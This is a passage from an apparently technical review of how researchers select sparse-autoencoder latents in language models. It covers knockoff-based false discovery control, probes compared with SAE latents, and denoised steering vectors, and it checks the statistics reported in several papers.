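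The correlations between latents limit how large s can be. For two latents with variance 1 and a positive correlation r, s can be at most 2(1 − r). If r is 0.6, s can be 0.8. Each knockoff then has a correlation of 0.6 with the other latent, just as the original does, and only 0.2 with its own original. If r is 0.95, s can be at most 0.1, and each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. The method then has little power to detect a real association, a serious drawback for SAEs with many near-duplicate latents.

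Next, the analyst trains one model to predict the label from the originals and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar uses logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero. Each latent gets a score:

W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A large positive W means that the model relied much more on the original latent than on its knockoff. If a latent adds no information beyond the other latents, the model is equally likely to rely more on the original or on the knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive.

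This symmetry provides an estimate of the number of false discoveries. For any threshold t, the number of useless latents with W of at least t should be about the same as the number with W of −t or lower. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every latent with W of at least t. Suppose 30 latents reach 0.5 and one falls to −0.5 or below. The ratio is 2/30, or 0.067, which is acceptable for q = 0.1. If 40 latents reach 0.4 and four fall to −0.4 or below, the ratio is 5/40, or 0.125, so 0.4 is too low. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 0.1 requires at least ten selected latents. A concept that the SAE represents with three excellent latents and no weaker ones would probably produce an empty list.

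### Sentiment latents in a small model

Enkhbayar tested the method on one layer of Pythia-70M, using an SAE with 32,768 latents. The texts were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. Estimating the covariances reliably requires more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With a target rate of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it.

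The threshold rule implies that at most 11 latents lie at or below −0.158, a count the paper doesn't report. With 129 latents selected, 1 plus that count can be at most 12.9, a tenth of 129. If the symmetry holds, having 129 latents on one side and at most 11 on the other is strong evidence that many of the selected latents help to predict sentiment labels. This is the best evidence in the study, better than the figures Enkhbayar emphasizes.

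The filter that reduced 32,768 latents to 512 did not use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test towards sentiment. But it discarded over 98% of the latents and favoured those that fire very often. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that a similar filter, which ranks latents by how often they fire, returned "most interpretable" latents that all had "the" as their top token. Average activation also depends on how strongly a latent fires, but seven of Enkhbayar's ten highest-scoring latents fired on more than half the sentences. One of the other three fired on only 5.2%, which suggests that rarer latents can be informative too, and the filter may have removed many of them.

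### What the false discovery rate guarantees

A false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so one run could contain 5% false discoveries and another 20%. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which is stronger than the guarantee. The knockoffs are also random, so a second draw would select a somewhat different set of latents from the same sentences. Enkhbayar used one random seed, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't show how many of the 129 would be selected again in another draw.

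The guarantee also requires knockoffs with the right distribution. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the Gaussian is a substitute for the latents' true distribution, but claims in the introduction that the guarantee holds without assuming normality. Latents are clearly not Gaussian. The one that fired on 5.2% of sentences is exactly zero on nearly all the others, whereas its Gaussian knockoff is almost never zero and is often negative. Exchanging the two columns would be easy to detect, so the symmetry behind the threshold is only approximate. Estimating the Gaussian's covariance matrix adds further error, since 512 latents have more than 131,000 variances and covariances.

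These errors may not matter much, because logistic regression depends heavily on means and correlations, which the knockoffs roughly match. Shuffling the sentiment labels and running the procedure many times would be a simple check. Every latent would then be unrelated to the labels, so at a target of 0.1 the method should select nothing in at least 90% of runs. Enkhbayar doesn't report such a check.

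The paper also wrongly treats the other 383 latents as noise and concludes that 75% of the latents it examined carry no relevant signal. Controlling false discoveries does not limit how many real associations the method misses. Latents that duplicate each other are especially easy to miss. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything once the model has the other, so both count as useless under the Model-X definition, even though either would be a good predictor alone.

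Based on Enkhbayar's own figures, the selection may have missed some associations. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive W, and 203 of these fell short of the threshold. The other 180 were negative or zero, at least 169 of them above −0.158. If every latent between −0.158 and 0.158 were useless, there should be about as many positive scores as negative ones in that range. The surplus of up to 34 positive scores suggests that some unselected latents carry signal, though it could also be chance.

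Enkhbayar also says that the latents with the most negative scores, down to −0.445, encode misleading patterns. But the method relies on useless latents having negative scores about half the time, and some of them will be the most negative. A score can be negative whenever a latent's column and its fake are hard to distinguish and the regression happens to put more weight on the fake. Calling these latents misleading would require evidence from new texts that they push predictions the wrong way.

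Enkhbayar also highlights a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40, which is the average W of the selected latents (0.363) divided by the average absolute W of the rest (0.067). Sorting guarantees a ratio above 1, because every selected latent scored at least 0.158 and nearly all the others lie closer to zero. Taking the top quarter of random numbers from a bell curve gives a ratio of about 2 without any signal, so the paper's suggestion that a ratio of 2 to 3 is already meaningful can't be right here. The paper's own ratio is higher, so some of the separation may be real. The paper also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between selected and unselected latents, but the same random numbers give a d of about 2.7.

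The last figure is a classification accuracy of 77.4%. One passage in the paper attributes it to the selected latents alone, and another to the model with all 512 latents and their knockoffs. Both passages describe accuracy on the training sentences. The larger model has 1,024 coefficients, one for every four sentences, so it can fit some chance patterns in the training data. Accuracy on new sentences would be more informative, as would a comparison with a classifier that uses the language model's activations directly.

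### Real associations with the wrong thing

A latent that tracks something other than the concept can pass even a perfect test for chance findings. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found several such latents while training classifiers on SAE latents. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single latent reached 0.99 on several news-topic datasets. The same latent perfectly separated short texts from long ones in another dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length.

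In another dataset, a latent that fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts more likely to end in a space. Both associations are real and would appear again in new texts from the same dataset, and a larger sample would make them more significant. Removing them requires matching the groups for final punctuation as well as length.

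### Association and the effects of intervention

Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with a concept doesn't imply causal importance. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how far the two diverge.

In their simple example, two numbers in the activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe (a simple classifier or regression on the activations) that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly. But changing only the first number has no effect on the output, even though the probe's coefficient implies that raising it by one would raise the output by one. Ordinary text can't reveal this mismatch, because the two numbers never differ in it.

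Guo and colleagues studied four language models, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They chose latents with one set of prompts and tested interventions on another. One selection method scored each latent's importance and then applied Benjamini-Hochberg. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked of the 39 latents selected for this task barely changed that probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. (Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results.)

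The wider experiment compared two ways of predicting whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer. One used the association between the latent and the answer, and the other used the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the edit begins. The gradient gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the association in only 17% to 35%. The association was right less than half the time partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, and many of the selected latents were active only on earlier ones.

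Choosing latents by gradient also produced sets with larger effects on new prompts than choosing by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every combination of model and task. The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates the effect they measured. The estimate is local, however, and it failed for most latents when activations were pushed to five times the observed maximum. To steer a model, it therefore makes sense to shortlist latents statistically and then rank them by the effect of the planned intervention.

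Other work from 2026 applies the correction for multiple testing to interventions on latents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg to decide which latents significantly change the model's output when switched off. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* instead computes an e-value for each latent from pairs of runs with and without it. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the latent has no effect, so the e-value of such a latent has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Khera's e-values stay valid however often researchers check the results, so they can stop testing once the evidence is strong enough.

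To select among many latents, Khera uses a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg called e-BH. It sorts the e-values of all m latents from largest to smallest and selects the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m / (k × q) and q is the target false discovery rate. This controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between latents, so exclusion between latents is no longer a problem. But the threshold is high. To select 100 of 32,768 latents at a target rate of 0.1, each needs an e-value of at least about 3,277. Narrowing the candidates on other data first lowers m and makes the threshold much easier to reach.

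### Comparing selected latents with an ordinary probe

If selected latents capture a concept cleanly, a classifier that uses only those latents should do well when the training data are poor, because it has fewer irrelevant inputs to learn from than a probe on the full activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included spotting basketball players' names, detecting happy tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

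For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation on the last token differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly, including ordinary logistic regression. In most experiments, they tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options would help. They chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes available and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test set.

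With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.

To test the effect of noisy labels, Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and left the test labels intact. Because flipped labels also make the validation data unreliable, the researchers compared a single SAE probe, with 128 latents, directly with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe outperformed logistic regression on some datasets but was no better on average, and its performance worsened as the noise increased.

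Part of the reason may be that the noisy labels also determine which latents the probe uses. If the classes are balanced and a share f of labels is wrong, every real difference between the class averages is multiplied by 1 − 2f, while chance differences stay about the same size. With 30% of labels flipped, a latent's d would drop from 0.8 to about 0.3, which is below the hundredth-largest chance value in the earlier example with 100 texts in each group.

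The results for shifted data are more informative because they show how individual latents fail. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered texts, such as translations or texts with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It did not fire on the French translation of the phrase. Its label mentions living rooms and parlours but doesn't indicate that the latent works mainly in English.

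Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that irrelevant latents in the probe caused the drop in AUC under the shift. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels seemed, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. On the third, they judged that removing latents did not work. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last had a label about laboratory equipment, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, 0.648. Either its label was wrong or the French test set had an unintended pattern, and they did not investigate which.

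SAEs looked better on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

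Over all the sentences, however, the two had about the same accuracy against the vote, so the latent must have done worse where the original label was right. A classifier that follows the training labels less closely tends to show this pattern. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences with logistic regression once they checked where its predictions differed from the labels.

A similar reversal occurred when they used every token instead of only the last. Taking each latent's maximum over the text raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they let the competing probes combine tokens too. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared during the project once they had worked harder on the alternative.

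### Known and unknown concepts

These results don't settle whether the latents match the model's true features. A commenter on the post argued that even an ideal SAE, with one accurate latent for every feature, might do worse than an ordinary probe. For example, the layer might not represent the concept with a few features, in which case an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues. The paper similarly concedes that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

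Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance and can collect examples of it, so a method that learns directly from those examples has an advantage. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents may lack information that an ordinary probe can use. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. They don't rule out success with known concepts, and they cite some positive results.

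*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on headlines. The method trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of the texts, selects latents that predict the outcome and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Movva and colleagues report that the method produced twice as many significant findings as the methods they compared it with, and used far less computation than recent methods based on language models. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2026) extends the idea to scientific experiments, using SAE latents to look for treatment effects that nobody specified in advance, for example in videos of ants.

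Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have identified a concept from a latent, they can mark which texts contain that concept and test the association without using the latent again. If the latent fires on only half the headlines that express surprise, the hypothesis can still be correct, and testing with the new annotations will show this.

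Searching for unknown concepts still involves thousands of comparisons, so analysts need to check the results on texts they didn't use for selection. If an analyst tests 100 selected hypotheses on new texts at a significance level of 0.01 each, chance alone should produce about one false finding, compared with 328 in a search of the whole dictionary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits its data this way, choosing latents on one part and evaluating them on another.

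An analyst looking for the latents for a concept such as sentiment or reasoning knows the concept but not which latents carry it. If the aim is only to detect the concept, Kantamneni and colleagues' results are a good reason to prefer an ordinary probe. But a probe gives a single direction without separating the parts that make it up. Kantamneni and Engels ran their ordinary probe over a large body of text and found that it relied on punctuation, an irrelevant cue, but they doubt this would have worked if punctuation had been only the second or third strongest cue. An analyst who inspects each latent in a selected list can find weaker cues too.

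## Building a denoised concept vector for steering

Selected latents can also help to change what a model writes. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, so that its output moves towards a concept or away from it:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the concept vector, and α sets the strength. The model's weights don't change. Researchers usually compute v from a contrast set, so v also picks up any difference between the two groups of texts besides the concept, such as more book reviews among the favourable ones. Zhao and colleagues use an SAE to reduce the share of v that comes from these unwanted differences.

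### Two standard concept vectors

The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The linear-probe vector comes from a classifier. Training chooses weights w and an offset b so that

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

fits the labels as well as possible, and w then serves as the concept vector.

Even with unlimited data, the difference in means and the probe's weights can point in different directions, and a direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one for steering. Suppose the first entry of the activation is the strength of the concept plus the formality of the text, and the second entry is formality alone. If formality varies equally in both groups, the difference in means points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel formality, so its weights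 point along (1, −1). That probe detects the concept perfectly, but steering with its weights also lowers the second entry, which later layers may process as informal text.

### Amplifying the selected latents

The method of Zhao and colleagues, Sparse Autoencoder-Denoised Concept Vectors (SDCV), starts by running the contrast set through the model and the SAE. It then scores each latent by how far apart its average activations in the two groups are, relative to their variances. The preprint gives the denominator as σ_p² + σ_p², which counts the positive group's variance twice. This is probably a misprint for σ_p² + σ_n², the sum of the two groups' variances. The printed formula would have a zero denominator for any latent that never fires on the positive texts. A reimplementation should use both variances.

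SDCV then multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring latents by a number m and leaves all other latents unchanged. The decoder turns the result back into an activation vector, and SDCV adds back the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, computed before the change. Finally, it recomputes the difference in means, or retrains the probe, on the modified activations.

For the difference in means, the effect of all these steps fits in one line. The original activation is x = Dz + c + e. Multiplying the activations of the selected set S by m changes only their terms, so the modified activation is

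x′ = x + (m − 1) × (sum over i in S of zᵢdᵢ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

v′ = v + (m − 1) × (sum over i in S of Δᵢdᵢ)

where Δᵢ is the latent's mean activation on positive texts minus its mean on negative ones. The new vector is the old one plus an extra helping of what the selected latents already contributed.

SDCV therefore reduces the noise's share of the vector without removing any of the noise. The unselected part of v keeps its full size while the selected part grows. With m = 1, v′ equals v, and as m increases, the direction of v′ approaches the one that the selected latents alone define. The vector also keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, including any part of the concept that no latent captured, but the share of this remainder shrinks along with the noise.

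Suppose the original vector has a concept component of 1 and a noise component of 2, at right angles, and each lies along a single latent. The cosine between the vector and the concept is 1/√5, or 0.45. If SDCV selects the concept latent and multiplies its component by m = 10, the components become 10 and 2, and the cosine rises to 0.98. If it selects the noise latent, they become 1 and 20, and the cosine falls to 0.05. If it selects both, they become 10 and 20, and the cosine stays at 0.45.

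The result thus depends on which latents SDCV selects, and it selects them using the same contrast set that put the noise into the vector. It can reduce differences that separate the two groups of reviews weakly, such as accidents of a few texts, but it amplifies strong confounds. If a latent for books separates the groups as well as the latents for praise do, SDCV will select and amplify it too.

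Even a correctly chosen latent limits how closely the steering vector can match the concept if the latent's decoder direction is off, for example because of hedging. A latent that points 17 degrees away from the concept has a cosine of 0.96 with it, and the vector's cosine with the concept approaches that value as m grows. Amplification also lengthens the vector, from 2.2 to 10.2 in the example, so m acts as a second strength setting unless one rescales the vector. A fair comparison gives both vectors the same length or uses the best strength for each.

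The formula doesn't cover the linear probe, because its weights come from a new training run. If an input becomes ten times as large, a classifier can make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight on it. With plentiful data and no penalty on large weights, amplification would therefore tilt the probe's vector away from the selected latents. It tilts the vector toward them when the penalty is strong, or when there are so few texts that many classifiers separate them perfectly, because training then tends to rely more on inputs that can separate the groups with small weights, as amplified latents can. Zhao and colleagues report gains for probes as well, so one of these last two conditions probably holds in their setting.

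### Gains measured on fifty prompts

Zhao and colleagues tested SDCV on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. According to the abstract of the published version, it improved steering success by 4% to 16% across six concepts, for both kinds of vector. Each test uses 50 prompts, so one prompt equals 2 percentage points, and the improvements correspond to 2 to 8 prompts.

Two extra successes are weak evidence, because a sign test gives a p-value of 0.5 when two prompts change from failure to success and none change back. Eight changes in one direction give about 0.008. But a net gain of eight can also come from twelve prompts gained and four lost, which gives about 0.08.

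The smallest gain, for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), is below the range in the abstract. Steering with the ordinary difference-in-means vector changed the outcome on 14 of the 50 prompts (28%), and the denoised one raised this to 15 (30%). This gain would be within the range if the range refers to relative gains, since 30 is 7% more than 28, but the abstract is unclear on this. There was also little room for improvement, because Llama-3.1-8B already succeeded on 34 prompts without steering, which left 16 (32%) for steering to change.

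A larger concern is that SDCV has more settings to tune. Zhao and colleagues tried a range of values for k, m and the strength, whereas an ordinary vector has only the strength. Their preprint lists one set of texts for generating the vectors and one for testing, but none for tuning. If they chose the settings by their results on the test prompts, SDCV had more chances to score well by chance. With a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate on 50 prompts has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best of 5 equally good settings would then score about 8 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 13 points too high, which is a gap of 5 points without any real difference between the methods. These figures assume independent results. Settings tested on the same prompts tend to succeed and fail together, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still account for gains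 at the lower end of the range.

To test their claim that the latents SDCV had not selected are noise, Zhao and colleagues amplified those latents instead. In the example with two components, this turns (1, 2) into (1, 20). The comparison can show that the selected latents carry more of the concept than the others, but not that the others carry none of it, because a diluted signal would also steer less effectively than a concentrated one. Amplifying k random latents that fire about as often as the selected ones would be a stricter control.

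Several methods steer with selected latents alone, which is close to what SDCV approaches for large m, so their results are relevant here. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four such methods with ordinary vectors on three tasks: handling conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxic language. Each experiment used five random seeds. The table gives average success rates in per cent and includes one of the four SAE methods, which selects latents by the difference in their mean activations.

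| Model and task | No steering | Difference in means | Linear probe | Selected latents | Selected latents with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
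| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

Selected latents beat the ordinary difference in means in five of the six rows. On knowledge conflicts with Gemma-2-2B, none of the four SAE methods reached the ordinary vector's 60.3%, with or without neighbours. The gain on sentiment with Llama-2-7B was large, but the fluency score fell from 4.37 with the ordinary vector to 3.98. On balance, these results support the idea that dropping or shrinking the unselected part of a vector can help, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model and the task.

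The last column of the table shows a correction for split concepts. An SAE often divides one concept among several similar latents, and some of them rank low even though they steer well. Liu and colleagues therefore take the highest-ranked latents as a core and add the latents whose decoder directions are most similar to the core's, each weighted by its cosine similarity. They found that success levels off or falls as k grows from 100 to 1,500. In another test, they kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 draws steered better than the top 100. A few would do so by chance even if the ranking were sound, so the results for k are better evidence that a high rank doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

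### How SAE steering compares with simple baselines

The broadest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. It uses 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and methods that need labeled data could learn from 144 examples per concept.

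To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They picked the best strength on five instructions and scored the other five, which avoids the tuning problem for that setting. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

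score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A vector that fills every answer with the concept but ruins the grammar therefore scores 0. The table shows averages over the four layers, with detection measured by AUC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
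| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen on labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, steered best by a wide margin, but it is a demanding standard because developers train these models to follow instructions. An ordinary difference in means also beat the SAE latents.

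The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means but scored less than half as high in steering, as the formality example would suggest. Choosing the SAE latent by how well it separated labeled texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. This result is a problem for SDCV, which also selects latents by how well they separate texts, although SDCV combines many latents and Wu and colleagues steered with only one at a time.

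They also attribute part of the poor SAE result to their automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests for one concept while the latent steers the model towards another.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark used the wrong latents. They first use a technique called the logit lens to guess what a latent promotes. They rescale the latent's decoder direction, multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

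An input score then measures how many of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly are on this list. An output score measures whether the latent promotes the listed tokens in practice. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly and look at the listed token that now ranks highest:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, minus the same quantity without steering

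For tokens near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is close to the increase in the token's probability. Computing the score takes one extra run of the model per latent and no labeled texts. In a random sample of latents from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late layers, but few latents had both.

Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on the AxBench concepts using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. Their own run without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, well short of the two- to threefold improvement reported in their abstract. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable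 judge may explain the rest of the improvement over the original benchmark.

That unexplained rise makes their comparison with supervised methods unreliable, because they took the scores of those methods from the original run. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 there, and a rerun might have raised its scores too. (They also write that their latents reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That is the ratio to LoRA, a form of finetuning, and the ratio to ReFT-r1 is 87%.) The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, whereas ReFT-r1 had to steer towards all 500. An analyst who needs a particular concept may find that the filter removed its latent.

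The output score also works best for concepts that have their own words. A latent for hair can raise the probability of "hair", but no short list of tokens stands for corrigibility. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, propose a criterion that needs no list. They amplify a latent and measure how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes:

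change in token confidence = −log(highest probability with the latent amplified) + log(highest probability without)

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is about −1.1. The most influential latents have large changes in either direction. This measure does not depend on which token becomes more likely, so it can show that a latent is influential but not that it promotes the right concept.

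Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs for three models and scored them with the AxBench procedure. Selecting latents by token confidence gave average scores of 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289 for the three models, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 when selecting by output score. These are gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is larger because it is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the unselected latents. The output score did better in three of the fifteen combinations of model and SAE design. The researchers ranked latents by token confidence, tested several subsets for steering and kept the best subset for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing by the steering results.

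Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent got a tag if the share of a post's words on which it fired predicted well whether the post had that tag. They kept the 50 best matches, and on several sites these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though worse than prompting. Removing their procedure's filter on the output score lowered the results only modestly. Latents with accurate labels therefore often caused what their labels describe, even when nobody had selected them for it. However, the 50 best matches are again an easy subset, with common topics and simple names, and prompting also improved with these labels.

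*SAE-SSV*, by He, Jin and colleagues, combines selecting latents by association with learning from the output. It trains classifiers to find a small set of relevant latents, then trains a steering vector within that set to produce the desired behaviour. This second step determines how much of each latent to use, whereas SDCV sets the proportions from the mean differences.

### Why an interpretable latent may steer badly

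A label normally describes when a latent fires, but steering uses the latent's decoder direction, and the effect depends on what later layers do with that direction. Arad and colleagues describe a layer 8 latent that fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength produced text that repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label was correct, but the model used the latent only as information about the current word, to predict the next one. A layer 22 latent with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 worked much better. At the right strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, and "hair" was the token the latent's decoder direction promoted most.

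Some latents have high scores on both measures and still steer oddly. One that fires on "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, because "lenses" often follows "contact". Both words were on the latent's list of 20 tokens, so the output score counted this as a success.

An SAE's interpretability only weakly predicts how well it steers. Wang and colleagues scored the interpretability of each of their 90 SAEs by how well a language model could use the labels to predict where the latents fire. They then compared the SAEs' ranking by this score with their ranking by steering. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.298. Without ties, that means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. After they selected latents by token confidence, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.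 But this comparison is between SAEs, and the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE rather than the selected latents. Latents with better labels may still steer better within one SAE, as the Stack Exchange experiment suggests.

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, raising the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction for every method, so a latent that needs high strength may damage the text before the concept appears. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected 300 latents by how much more often they fired on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discarded those that barely changed the output at any tested strength. A latent passed if it moved at least half a per cent of the probability from some tokens to others, so passing does not show that it can change a whole answer. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the latents failed at layer 20 and 46%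 failed at layer 36, so latents from a late layer may need far more strength than those from the middle of the model.

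## Testing when a latent fires and whether the model needs it

A label is a claim about which texts activate a latent. Researchers can test it directly by checking whether the latent fires on texts that fit the label and stays inactive on texts that don't. Steering tests the label only indirectly, because a latent with a correct label may still steer badly. To test the separate question of whether the model needs the latent, researchers remove it.

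### Automated labels and rare concepts

Once a language model has labeled a latent from its top-activating texts, researchers usually score the label. Another model uses the label to predict which new texts activate the latent, and better predictions give the label a higher score. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace this procedure to earlier work on single neurons.

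If the test set is balanced, with as many positive texts as negative ones, a high score can give a false picture of how the latent behaves on ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of the texts that contain its concept and on 10% of those that don't. In a test with 100 texts of each kind, it fires on 90 with the concept and 10 without. Its precision, the share of activating texts that contain the concept, is 90%. But the concept may occur in only one ordinary text in 1,000. Among 100,000 such texts, the latent fires on 90 of the 100 with the concept and on 9,990 of the 99,900 without it. Its precision is then 90 / 10,080, or 0.9%. In general,

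precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of texts with the concept, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. To reach a precision of 50% in this example, the latent could fire on only about one in 1,100 of the texts without the concept. A test with 100 negative texts can't measure a rate that low.

The same arithmetic applies to the labelling score. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, and the predicting model accepts 90% of the activating texts and 10% of the others as fitting the label. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 90%, but on ordinary text the latent fires on only 0.9% of the texts the model accepts. The score is the same whether the model accepts too many texts, the label is too broad, or the latent misses nearly every case of its concept.

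Reading a latent's top-activating texts doesn't reveal its misses either, because the latent fired on every text in the list. If the 20 strongest texts are all about watermelons, the collection might contain 25 texts about watermelons or 25,000, and the list doesn't show how many of them the latent missed. The hidden misses include any caused by absorption, where a more specific latent fires instead.

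### Checking latents on new texts

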